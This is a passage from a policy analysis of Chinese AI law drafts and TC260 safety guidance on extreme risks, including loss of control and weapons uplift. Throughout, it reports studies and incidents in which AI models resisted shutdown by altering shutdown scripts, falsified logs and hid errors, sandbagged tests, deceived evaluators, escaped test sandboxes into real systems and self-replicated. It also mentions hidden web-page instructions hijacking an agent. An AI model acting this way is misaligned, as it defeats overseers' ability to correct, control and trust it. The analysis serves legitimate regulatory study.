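Article 26 has four groups of high-risk activities. The table below shows how far each might reach weapons uplift and loss of control.

| High-risk group | Could it cover weapons uplift? | Could it cover loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Activities affecting life, safety or major property | Yes, if officials count what a malicious user might do | Yes, if officials count harm that a system might cause after escaping supervision |
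| Activities affecting fundamental rights or major public interests | Possibly, as a threat to the public interest | Possibly, on the same ground |
| AI in critical infrastructure, courts, administrative enforcement, education, employment, finance or healthcare | Rarely, because the danger seldom depends on these uses | Yes in these fields, but not in an AI company's laboratory |
| AI with certain capabilities that may trigger systemic risk | Poorly, because no listed capability describes it | Possibly, under a generous reading |

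The fourth group seems the natural place for extreme risks, because it depends on what an AI system can do. According to AI Safety in China, an activity belongs to this group if it could set off a systemic risk and involves one of five capabilities: spreading material on a large scale, making automated decisions, deep synthesis, mobilising society and spreading across borders.

Much of this list comes from older Chinese rules on online information and personal data. The CAC has regulated deep synthesis (AI-generated or AI-edited media) since 2023, and providers must already file algorithms and chatbots that have the capacity for social mobilization. The Personal Information Protection Law defines automated decision-making as using computer programs to analyse people's behaviour, interests, finances, health or credit and then make decisions. The other two capabilities concern how widely something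 spreads.

None of the five groups describes help with making weapons. A specialised model that designs toxins for a few hundred chemists doesn't spread content on a large scale or mobilise anyone, so its developer could reasonably argue that the fourth group doesn't apply, even if the toxins could kill many people. The first group is a better fit, since designing toxins can affect life and safety. But its wording most naturally describes direct effects, such as an error by a surgical robot. Officials would need to establish that a tool can "affect" life through what a malicious customer does with its output.

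The fourth group fits loss of control somewhat better. A regulator could argue that an agent that plans and acts without supervision makes automated decisions in the ordinary sense, and that an agent that copies itself to foreign servers has spread across a border. A company could reply that, under the privacy law's definition, a coding agent that disables its own monitoring hasn't engaged in automated decision-making, because it isn't analysing anyone's behaviour or credit.

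"Systemic risk" also needs a definition. In finance it means that one failure sets off many others. The EU's AI Act uses the term for risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including serious effects on public health, safety and security. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for these models, the systemic risks that developers should assess include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A Chinese ministry could define the phrase the same way in a departmental rule, or limit it to market panics and online rumours. Given the other items in the list where the phrase appears, the narrower reading is a serious possibility.

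Much also depends under Article 26 on where an agent works, as a Chinese study shows. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave AI agents tasks they could complete only through malicious actions. Agents facing a possible shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep operating. AI Safety in China reported that eight of the ten advanced models tested had misalignment rates above 65%, and that stronger reasoning changed the form of the misconduct without reducing it. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke misconduct, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

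An agent that falsified its logs in a hospital would be high-risk under Article 26, because healthcare is on the list. The same agent might not be high-risk in its developer's laboratory, although engineers there would have the best chance of finding the problem before customers depended on it.

Much of this gap could be closed by adding an entry to Article 26 for models that give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or can evade human supervision. The entry could leave the tests to a ministry. A basic law can include such a clause. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of AI systems trained with more computing than a threshold set by presidential decree.

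### What the draft leaves to a risk statute

Classifying an activity as high-risk has little effect until a law attaches duties to it. The Nanjing draft covers the duties of four groups in only eight articles, so those articles can't contain much technical detail.

Deployers are the most promising of the four groups. EU law defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal use. If the Nanjing draft uses the word in the same way, a company that ran an agent only on its own servers would have duties even if it never offered the agent to the public. China's generative AI measures exempt such a company. Deployers' duties would help most if they included keeping reliable logs and being able to shut the system down.

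Chen's separate risk statute would have to settle most of the practical questions. For a new general-purpose model, lawmakers would need to decide:

- how much computing, or which test result, makes the model high-risk
- whether the company or the government runs the tests
- which results would prevent further training or release
- which incidents the developer must report, and how quickly
- who can order a shutdown, and on what evidence.

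Ministries could do some of this work before the risk statute passed. They currently lack clear statutory authority to require companies to test models for dangerous capabilities, and a basic law with broad duties for high-risk AI could provide it. But unless that law also established a permit, officials would still need a State Council regulation or another statute to give them the power to refuse permission for a dangerous model.

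There are good reasons to put risk in its own law. Legislators could amend it as models improved without reopening the basic principles, and specialists in dangerous capabilities could work on it without first settling disputes over copyright. It might be more specific about catastrophes than a law that also has to promote an industry.

The drawback of Chen's plan is that the legislature might pass the other laws but not the one on extreme risks. Companies and local governments have strong reasons to lobby for an innovation law, but nobody gains nearly as much commercially from a law on extreme risks. When safety duties and industry support are in the same bill, legislators who want the support have a reason to accept the duties. With separate bills, they could vote for the support and postpone the risk bill.

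Four laws would also take more legislative time than one, and two articles in state media in April 2026 opposed passing even a single unified AI law. If China adopts Chen's plan, the basic law should include at least a short requirement to test the most capable models and a power to stop dangerous ones. The later statute could then improve these provisions, and developers would have some obligations even if that statute never passed.

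### The Zhejiang draft and companies' complaints

Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School published its expert draft with the university's Digital Rule of Law Institute and two legislative research institutes. Caixin reported on the draft on 16 October 2026. Scholars told Caixin that the draft protected users through specific provisions while responding to companies' complaints about overlapping compliance requirements, too many procedures to complete in advance, and a heavy burden on small and medium-sized firms.

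The full text of the Zhejiang draft does not appear to be freely available online. Caixin's public summary describes no risk categories, pre-release procedures or duties for powerful models, and it does not mention loss of control or mass-casualty misuse. It is therefore unclear whether the draft addresses extreme risks.

The summary doesn't mention extreme risks, but this is only weak evidence that the draft ignores them. A news report for general readers will naturally begin with copied illustrations and face-swapped videos, which people already encounter. Press coverage of the third CASS Model Law also focused on copyright, even though that draft kept a permit system that officials could use against dangerous models.

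The companies' complaints still matter for extreme risks because the draft's response could strengthen or weaken control over dangerous models. The complaint about overlapping compliance requirements is the easiest to resolve safely. A company that launches an emotional chatbot may now have to file its algorithm, file the generative AI service, assess the companion service and take the project to an ethics committee. Combining the paperwork would save money without removing a useful test, and could give officials more time to examine the few models that might be very dangerous.

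Reducing the number of advance procedures is riskier, because extreme risks have to be dealt with before release. Removing a form that duplicates another would do no harm. Replacing a pre-release review with a promise to fix problems later would be reasonable for a shopping assistant, but not for a model that can help make a pathogen.

Relief for small firms also needs an exception for powerful models. Under China's official classification of 2011, a software company with fewer than 300 employees counts as small or medium-sized, however much it spends on computing. A well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model with fewer employees than that, and a team with far less money could build a specialised biological model. If the Zhejiang draft bases relief on a company's size alone, it could exempt developers whose models need the most careful testing.

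There are better ways to help small developers. The same week it introduced the draft, Caixin reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had created a separate large-model safety department to control risks from agents. A start-up with 30 engineers can't easily do the same. The government could offer start-ups free testing or a shared testing centre, which would lower their costs without leaving a dangerous model unchecked.

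Other drafts may have appeared that autumn. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* listed "expert draft AI Laws" as a topic in its 15 October 2026 issue. The plural could mean another group published a draft at about the same time, or it could refer to Zhejiang's draft together with earlier ones.

### How the later drafts compare

The 2026 drafts differ from their predecessors in purpose as well as length. The CASS team wanted a complete model for legislators, and Zhou and colleagues describe the third version as part of a shift towards a "more comprehensive and anticipatory legal architecture". The CUPL group put development first but still wrote detailed duties for critical AI. Nanjing's scholars wanted a common legal basis that others could build on.

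| Draft | Length | Main purpose | Provision most relevant to extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASS Model Law 1.0 (2023) | 73 articles | A complete model for legislators | Permits before the development of AI on the negative list; duties of human control |
| CUPL Scholars' Draft (2024) | 96 articles | Development, with extra duties for critical AI | Safety assessments of general-purpose AI based on its risks and capabilities |
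| Nanjing draft (April 2026) | 13 pages, at least 51 articles | A short basis for later laws and rules | Ban on terrorist uses; high-risk clause on systemic risk |
| Zhejiang draft (October 2026) | Not reported by Caixin | Users' rights and lighter compliance | Not established |

Unlike the older drafts, the Nanjing draft would explicitly ban the use of AI for terrorism. The CUPL draft mentions terrorists only in an article on international cooperation. The Nanjing draft's reference to systemic risk could also become useful if a later rule defined the term well.

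In most other respects, the Nanjing draft appears to cover extreme risks less. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, mentions no permit requirement before development, no special duties for foundation models, no value alignment requirement and no rule that people must be able to take over a system. A summary can omit important clauses, but Concordia AI would probably have reported such provisions, since its own Jason Zhou had singled out, in Webster and Zhou's forum, similar ones in the first CASS draft.

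Chen's plan for a separate risk statute explains much of this difference, so the draft's brevity doesn't show that Chen considers catastrophes unlikely. But lawmakers who borrowed only from the published text would find less to use against a dangerous model than in either earlier draft. The comparison can't be settled for the Zhejiang draft.

Extreme AI risks had been publicly raised by autumn 2026, so a lack of warnings can't explain why a draft written then would leave them out. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold. By 10 September, about five weeks before Caixin introduced the Zhejiang draft, China's AI regulator had raised loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology.

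## Official guidance that names loss of control

Unlike the CASS and CUPL drafts, official guidance mentions AI systems that copy themselves or deceive their testers. The fullest source is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The framework advises developers, companies and users, and regulators can't fine anyone for ignoring it.

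The advice still has some influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. After the second version came out, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the CAC as increasingly cautious about new binding rules and using the yearly updates to keep its influence. The CAC has since issued binding measures on companion services, but those deal with emotional harm.

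Companies also have reasons to follow the framework voluntarily. In a state television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at CUPL, called the framework a yardstick that regulators can use to judge a company's conduct. Wen added that companies that follow it may win more trust from users.

### From a future possibility to reported cases

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, under ethics. The other ethical risks are discrimination and upheaval in the traditional social order. The official English text describes AI acquiring outside resources, replicating itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and "attempting to seize control from humans". The Chinese wording is more guarded, and CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* translates it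 as a possibility that could not be ruled out.

Version 2.0 added a way that loss of control could happen, in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power, CNA reported. TC260 also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of the framework's governing principles. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in governance logic, from simply preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. That is a generous reading of one added principle, but the commentary appeared on the CAC's website, according to China Daily, and it included humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework should protect.

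By version 3.0, part of the problem had already happened. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has an entry on models that depart from expected behaviour, in the same list of model flaws as hallucination. To finish a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed passage gives three kinds of reported cases:

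- models that kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script
- models that noticed they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done
- models that broke out of an isolated test environment to raise their scores, and intruded into real systems outside.

TC260 doesn't name the models. The third case resembles an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face investigated. In a similar case in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, CNA reported.

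Reclassifying this behaviour from an ethical issue to a model flaw makes it easier to regulate. An inspector can test whether a model shuts down when ordered to, but can't measure the chance that some future AI will seek power.

TC260 still lists escape from human control among AI's wider effects on society. In the preface to version 3.0, it adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development by improving itself. It describes this acceleration as already visible and calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control.

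Version 3.0 also covers an agent that launches a cyberattack on its own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. TC260 says that in severe cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. The guidance goes further here than the first CASS Model Law, whose criteria for its negative list don't cover this kind of loss of control.

### Weapons and open models

The framework has covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from the start. According to version 1.0, AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use them. TC260 mainly recommended that developers keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training, and that they get better at tracing the end use of their systems to prevent uses such as weapons manufacturing.

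Version 2.0 put more emphasis on the risk that terrorists and extremists might extract weapons knowledge from a model or the documents it retrieves. TC260 described this as *shikong* (loss of control) over weapons knowledge and capabilities, although the AI is doing exactly what its user wants. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of *shikong* as applied to AI in Chinese-language writing, so a statute that used the term would need to define it.

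Version 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks that preoccupy American lawmakers, according to the South Korean news site OhmyNews. It also covers ideological security and "cognitive warfare", and it classifies foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk inherent to AI. TC260 uses *anquan* in its widest sense, so the catastrophic risks appear alongside many others.

Both of the 2024 precautions work poorly once a developer has published a model's weights. Users can train the model on the weapons data that was left out, and nobody can trace what a downloaded copy is doing. TC260 now recognises part of this problem, warning in Version 3.0 that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that developers can't repair every copy. This warning is hard to reconcile with the CUPL draft, which exempts free open-source AI from the law altogether.

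### Grading risks and preparing for emergencies

Version 1.0 proposed grading AI systems and registering those whose computing and reasoning capacities passed an unspecified threshold. Version 2.0 graded risks on five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, lists three criteria for the grading: where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used.

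Version 3.0 keeps the five levels, and each industry is expected to add detailed rules, OhmyNews reported. The intelligence criterion could cover capable models that the "public opinion" trigger misses. But the grading could still place a narrow model that designs toxins well below its real danger, unless the rules for biology correct for this.

A week after version 2.0, TC260 also published a practice guide for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. AI Safety in China noted that the guide doesn't explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. A company could therefore follow it closely and still have no plan for an agent that copies itself to someone else's servers.

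Version 3.0 is more ambitious. Its principle on loss of control calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, said companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results, and regulators would review and spot-check them. Emergency tests would run throughout a system's life, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). This layered checking is better than self-assessment alone, which is all the CUPL draft's pre-release duty would guarantee.

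The framework also calls for TC260 to "actively" study common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. Version 2.0 included the same call, as James Zhang and colleagues' *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) pointed out. TC260 repeated it a year later, so the guidelines apparently remain unwritten. Zhang and colleagues suggest a starting point. Their threshold for a catastrophe, which includes damage of at least billions of dollars, is meant to be consistent with the top tier of China's natural disaster relief plan, which Chinese officials already know how to use.

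### The May 2026 policy on agents

AI agents became a mainstream concern in China in early 2026, when an agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data, and the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users. AI Safety in China predicted that the episode would speed up existing work on agent standards.

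In May, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, an earlier version of the same Reuters report published by Prothom Alo.

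"Operational" suggests something more ordinary than an AI that seizes power, such as an agent that deletes a company's files because it misunderstood an instruction. The four abilities would help in both cases. The policy's weakness is that a duty to "improve" sets no minimum standard, so a developer could meet it by going from noticing one in ten unauthorised actions to noticing two in ten.

A 90-page TC260 report on agents identifies 11 threats, mostly near-term ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. According to AI Safety in China, the report's proposals for limits on autonomy and "system intervention mechanisms" show some concern about loss of control. An appendix to version 3.0 then sets out how to manage an agent from launch to retirement, which OhmyNews compares to managing an employee. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person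 approves high-risk operations. At retirement, the operator withdraws the agent's credentials and clears any processes still running.

Like withdrawing an employee's pass, revoking an agent's identity could fail if the holder has another means of access. An agent that has stolen another program's credentials, or copied itself to a server abroad, no longer depends on the identity its operator gave it. Tight permissions make such an escape less likely, so they are most useful when a developer applies them from the first tests onwards.

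### How a mandatory standard would bind developers

China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA that it would be the first of its kind in the world.

The prefix of a Chinese national standard shows how binding it is. GB/Z marks a guidance document, GB/T a recommended standard and plain GB a mandatory one. Under the Standardization Law, nobody may produce, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. The State Council approves mandatory standards or authorises another body to do so. They may cover only a few subjects, but these include health, safety and national security, so a standard on agent safety would easily qualify.

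A mandatory standard therefore gets its legal force from an existing statute, so China wouldn't need an AI law to adopt one. It has already done this for AI. When the labelling measures took effect in September 2025, so did a mandatory standard specifying how the labels must work.

Recommended standards can also become hard to avoid, as happened with the one that chatbot filing is based on. But a company that departs from a recommended standard can argue that it reached the same result another way, which it can't do with a mandatory standard.

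The standard's effect on extreme risks will depend on its tests. A useful test would give an agent a task in a realistic environment, order a shutdown that interrupts the task, and fail the agent if it resisted. Checking that the company has a written shutdown procedure would be a weak test. Weak tests are a real possibility because China's first national standards on AI security, published in 2025, dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China.

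Some steps give reason to expect improvement. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, and its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, used the first meeting to call for anticipating frontier risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February. But the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories, according to AI Safety in China. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television in September that regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails was still missing and urgently needed, 央广网 reported.

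Even a strict standard might not apply to an agent that runs only in its developer's laboratory, because it would cover products and services, as the CASS negative list does. The Standardization Law also leaves most penalties to other laws, such as the Product Quality Law, which suits robots better than online agents. For online agents, regulators would probably rely on the Cybersecurity Law, which requires network products and services to meet mandatory national standards.

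### What officials said in 2026

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Chinese President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should pay close attention to its risks, according to Prothom Alo. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Xi repeated the point about control in Washington in September.

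On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass test environments, get around safety boundaries and attack real production systems. Version 3.0 described the same behaviour two weeks later.

CNA found that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as a powerful but governable technology, with risks that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. Official warnings about loss of control therefore don't mean that Beijing expects AI to wipe out humanity. When American AI executives called for slower development in September, China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering". The next day its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The two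 statements are consistent if the ministry thinks the danger is real but manageable.

Priorities also differ within the government. In an article that month, state security minister Chen Yixin listed six AI risks: threats to political security, cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopoly, strain on social governance and changes in warfare (HK01, *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*). AI escaping human control isn't among them. In November 2025, CAICT had ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority, judging it very severe but unlikely in the near term (AI Safety in China). The incidents of 2026 weaken that estimate of likelihood, at least for models that break out of tests.

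Tse told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. The framing affects regulation because officials who believe AI is governable will tend to ask for better controls on each system, and are less likely to prepare for a case where the controls fail and the only safe choice is not to build the system. But Chinese officials were willing to wait in 2023, when companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI.

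### What would need a higher law

The guidance now describes extreme risks more fully than the published drafts do. It covers self-replication, deception of testers, refusal to shut down, help with making weapons, and self-improvement, and TC260 can revise it every year. But the drafts provide stronger legal powers. Under the CASS Model Law, officials could refuse a permit, suspend dangerous work or impose a fine, none of which a standards committee like TC260 can do.

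Technology analyst Poe Zhao gave an example of the difference in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, published in The Indian Express. Version 3.0 recommends that developers validate safety during training, but it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to continuing access to that training. The generative AI measures let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but only for services offered to the public.

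The table sorts the guidance's main ideas by the lowest-ranking instrument that could make them binding.

| Idea in the guidance | What could make it binding |
|---|---|
| Limited permissions and human approval for agents on the market | A mandatory standard |
| Shutdown and deception tests before an agent goes on sale | A mandatory standard |
| Registration of systems above a computing threshold | A departmental rule, if a higher-ranking law gives the ministry a basis for the duty |
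| Safety checks during training, with access for outside evaluators | A State Council regulation or a statute |
| Keeping AI under human control, through a power to refuse release or halt training | A State Council regulation or a statute |

The State Council could adopt most of these ideas by regulation, and faster than the legislature could pass a statute. A new crime of reckless release would still need a statute.

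Once a disaster has begun, the Emergency Response Law already lets governments restrict equipment and stop business activities that could make it worse. It is much less clear that officials could use the law against a model that had only failed a test.

Scholars have started to combine the two kinds of text. In spring 2026, the CASS group outlined ten changes for a version 4.0 of the Model Law. One would address the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models by requiring developers to monitor, assess and take technical measures against catastrophes that loss of control or cascading failures might cause. Another would extend these duties to agents. The CUPL group called in an article for a legal framework with frontier safety standards, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. According to AI Safety in China, which described both proposals, a national AI law had become more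 likely to include such risks.

According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui of CASS has also proposed a power that guidance can't grant, which would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict criteria to prevent abuse. A test for deception or resistance to shutdown, of the kind version 3.0 makes possible, could serve as one of those criteria.

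## What legal scholars disagree about: planning for the worst case, and whether to legislate now

Zhou Hui has proposed giving officials the power to suspend dangerous AI. They would need this power most before a disaster, when they couldn't yet prove that one was coming. Chinese legal scholars disagree about how much a law should require when the evidence is this uncertain. They also disagree about whether China should pass a general AI law soon or keep adding narrower rules.

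### Weng Chunlu's "Chernobyl accident"

Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior Communist Party officials, wants the law to prepare for the worst case. In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (2025), he compares an extreme AI failure to the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. His argument has six steps:

1. Modern technology can create dangers that halt the progress it brings. Nuclear power did so at Chernobyl, and AI could do the same.
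2. People may fail to act in time. Some AI failures are "black swans", which nobody predicts. Others are "grey rhinos", visible threats that grow while people profit from them or get used to them.
3. People often can't follow how an AI system reaches its answers, so they swing between blind trust and suspicion.
4. Automated decisions can be irreversible. A self-driving car may detect a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second, which leaves no time for anyone to step in. Small errors can then set off larger ones, especially when many AI systems interact.
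5. Punishment after the event works badly. Many small mistakes by data suppliers, engineers and operators may combine, so it is hard to identify who was responsible. Even a correct judgment can't undo the damage.
6. Because people can't reliably predict how AI will develop, safety rules should treat the worst case as certain to happen and require defences against it in advance.

By the worst case, Weng means that AI escapes human control and that shared values, science and social order break down.

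The sixth step is the most controversial. Regulators usually weigh the size of a harm against its probability. Suppose a disaster would cost 10 trillion yuan. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 each year, the expected loss is 100 million yuan a year, and prevention is worth roughly that much at most. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the limit rises to 10 billion. Nobody knows the probability of a loss of control. Under the CUPL Scholars' Draft a company could cite a low one, but under Weng's rule it couldn't argue that an escape was too unlikely to prepare for.

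Taken literally, Weng's rule of planning for the worst case would justify almost any expense, and even a ban on AI. Weng doesn't want a ban and describes such planning as a floor under technical progress. His rule makes most sense when applied to design. Engineers design a reactor's containment on the assumption that the core will overheat, even though they think that unlikely. In the same way, a developer could design its laboratory's security on the assumption that a model will try to escape, without making that assumption when deciding whether to train the model.

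### Thresholds, cut-offs and redundancy

Weng derives three kinds of safeguard from this argument. The first is a safety threshold, the point in a system's development beyond which people could no longer control its risks. Developers would keep adjusting it, using data on the system's internal state, its surroundings and past incidents. They would have to justify each adjustment to outside reviewers and show users the current safety level. Adjustment is sensible because a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. But the outside review comes after the adjustment, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to loosen the threshold before justifying the change. A regulator should approve any loosening in advance.

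For the worst case itself, Weng proposes a long list of measures:

- continuous monitoring of how a system reaches its decisions, as well as what it produces
- an ethics check in the core of the system that it can't bypass
- a physical cut-off that works independently of the software, like a circuit breaker
- monthly audits of models that can write code on their own
- a deposit from those responsible for robots, in proportion to the greatest damage the machine could do
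- a worldwide freeze on certain functions of similar systems once any region detects an extreme risk
- lifelong liability for the team that developed the system.

The physical cut-off is the most practical of these. The CASS Model Law requires people to be able to take over listed AI "at any time", and a separate switch would give an inspector something definite to test. It would work on a model running in one data centre, but not on one that had copied itself elsewhere. At Chernobyl, a flaw in the control rods briefly increased the reactor's power when the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, so an AI cut-off needs testing under bad conditions.

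The rule for monthly audits quickly became outdated. Nearly every leading general-purpose model can now write code, so a rule triggered by that ability would cover many that pose little danger. A model's result on a self-copying test would be a better trigger. Weng doesn't explain who could order a worldwide freeze, which would need an international agreement. Lifelong liability might make engineers more careful, but it might also discourage them from reporting near misses.

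His third safeguard is redundancy, meaning several different defences, so that one flaw can't defeat them all. A city that runs its services with the newest AI would keep a simple offline system that could supply water and power. For each point of risk, developers would prepare at least three backup plans using different technical methods, and an outside body would test them.

Offline controls would also limit the damage from a cyberattack, whether a criminal or an escaped agent launched it, but they wouldn't stop someone from using a model to make a pathogen. Weng's scheme as a whole would do little against deliberate misuse, because most of his examples are systems that go wrong on their own, such as trading programs and medical tools. A model that helps a terrorist may be working normally and fully under its developer's control. A law based on Weng's scheme would need a separate test for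 whether a model makes it easier to build weapons.

### Exemptions combined with safeguards

Other scholars think China can keep its rules light for most developers and still guard against extreme risks. Zhu Yue, an assistant professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, led a team that argued this in *Science* in October 2025. They describe a system with six pillars and, according to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), conclude that it has encouraged open-source innovation while keeping safety risks under control.

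Several of the pillars reduce the burden on developers. No one has to file a model with a regulator if they publish it on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, or use it only for academic work. Specialised internet courts settle disputes over new technology efficiently. Companies can introduce products gradually, moving from closed tests to real use, as makers of driverless cars do. As an example of restraint, the researchers cite mandatory ethics reviews for certain high-risk work.

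These scholars take extreme risks seriously. According to Xinhua, they want states and international bodies to enforce standards against "recklessness and misuse" involving the most advanced AI, and they defend openness as a condition for the global cooperation this requires. Their wording echoes *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warns of large-scale misuse and an irreversible loss of control. The computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, who co-wrote that article, work at Tsinghua University, so this concern is also present in Chinese academic debate.

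The claim that risks are under control is much better supported for everyday harms than for catastrophes. If a rule on deepfakes fails, the failure will soon be clear from the thousands of victims. But a dangerous system can run for years without an accident, as Chernobyl's fourth reactor did for more than two years before it exploded.

Two of the pillars also conflict. A driverless car company can extend its trials street by street and withdraw the cars if something goes wrong, but a developer who publishes a model's weights gives everyone access at once, without filing, and can't withdraw them. The exemption would be safer if developers of the most capable models had to give testers access and pass their tests before publishing the weights, which wouldn't affect most open-source projects.

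### Sun Xiaoxia's objection to lists of risks

Sun Xiaoxia objects to using risk as the starting point for AI law. Sun heads Zhejiang University's Digital Rule of Law Institute, which helped produce the expert draft of October 2026. Four months before that draft, Sun published *中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China", 2026) in *Twenty-First Century*, a journal of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The essay describes public "risk anxiety" about harms ranging from discrimination and job losses to machines that dominate people. Sun thinks this anxiety leads to demands for early, strict and comprehensive regulation, and to laws built on lists of risks that treat very different AI systems as if they were the same.

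Part of the objection is about probability. Sun argues that people commit the conjunction fallacy when they imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence all arriving together, because several events together are less likely than any one of them. The point about probability is correct, but a law against several risks doesn't assume that all of them will happen, and one extreme event would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If three unrelated disasters each had a 5% chance, the chance of all three would be 1 in 8,000, but the chance of at least one would be about 14%.

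Sun's own proposal starts from the two characters in the Chinese word for intelligence, *zhineng* (智能). *Neng* is capability, or what a system can do and how fast. *Zhi* is judgement, which includes understanding, explanation and self-correction. Sun draws on the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program can handle symbols correctly without understanding them. Sun sees the main danger as a system with high capability and poor judgement, particularly when people mistake its fluency for understanding, and therefore proposes that the law match capability and judgement to a third element, the task (*shi*, 事).

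AI would develop through four stages. It would start out weak in both capability and judgement, then become strong in capability, then improve in judgement, and finally combine the two. Regulators would choose their tools according to the stage, and the balance would vary by field.

| Type of field | Examples | Sun's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Led by values | Courts, education | Judgement and human leadership come before efficiency |
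| Life and safety | Medicine, driving, the military | Capability and judgement must both meet hard safety standards |
| Competing interests and risk | Finance, public governance | Fairness, audits and due process come before efficiency |
| Content and efficiency | Media, industry | Efficiency comes first, within limits on copyright, truthfulness and labour protection |

The scheme would help a hospital decide whether a diagnostic tool is ready for patients. It suits extreme risks less well, because good judgement doesn't make a system safe. Sun measures judgement by how well a system reasons, explains, applies knowledge to new fields, and corrects itself. Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework describes models that noticed they were being tested and hid their abilities. Those models might do well on several of Sun's measures, so the final stage, which Sun treats as the mature one,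 could be the most dangerous for loss of control. Misuse is a similar problem, since a chemistry model can be well matched to a chemist's work and still help a poisoner.

Sun's definition of safety is more useful. Sun writes that an AI system is safe when its capability and judgement stay matched to a particular task and people can explain, supervise and correct what it does and hold someone accountable. In a loss of control, people can no longer supervise or correct the system. Sun adds that the law has to rely on outward tests, including tests of value alignment and human oversight, because it has no way to establish real understanding inside a machine. A legislature could adopt this definition without the four stages. Nothing public shows whether the Zhejiang draft did so.

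Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University also wanted less emphasis on risk, but for a different reason. In the 2024 collection of essays, they wrote that AI's technical risks were becoming stable and easy to classify, and that even more powerful products, such as Sora and Claude, had not produced effects far beyond what lawmakers had imagined. They concluded that the law's first goal should be to promote innovation. The incidents of 2026, in which models broke out of test environments and intruded into real systems, are strong evidence against their premise.

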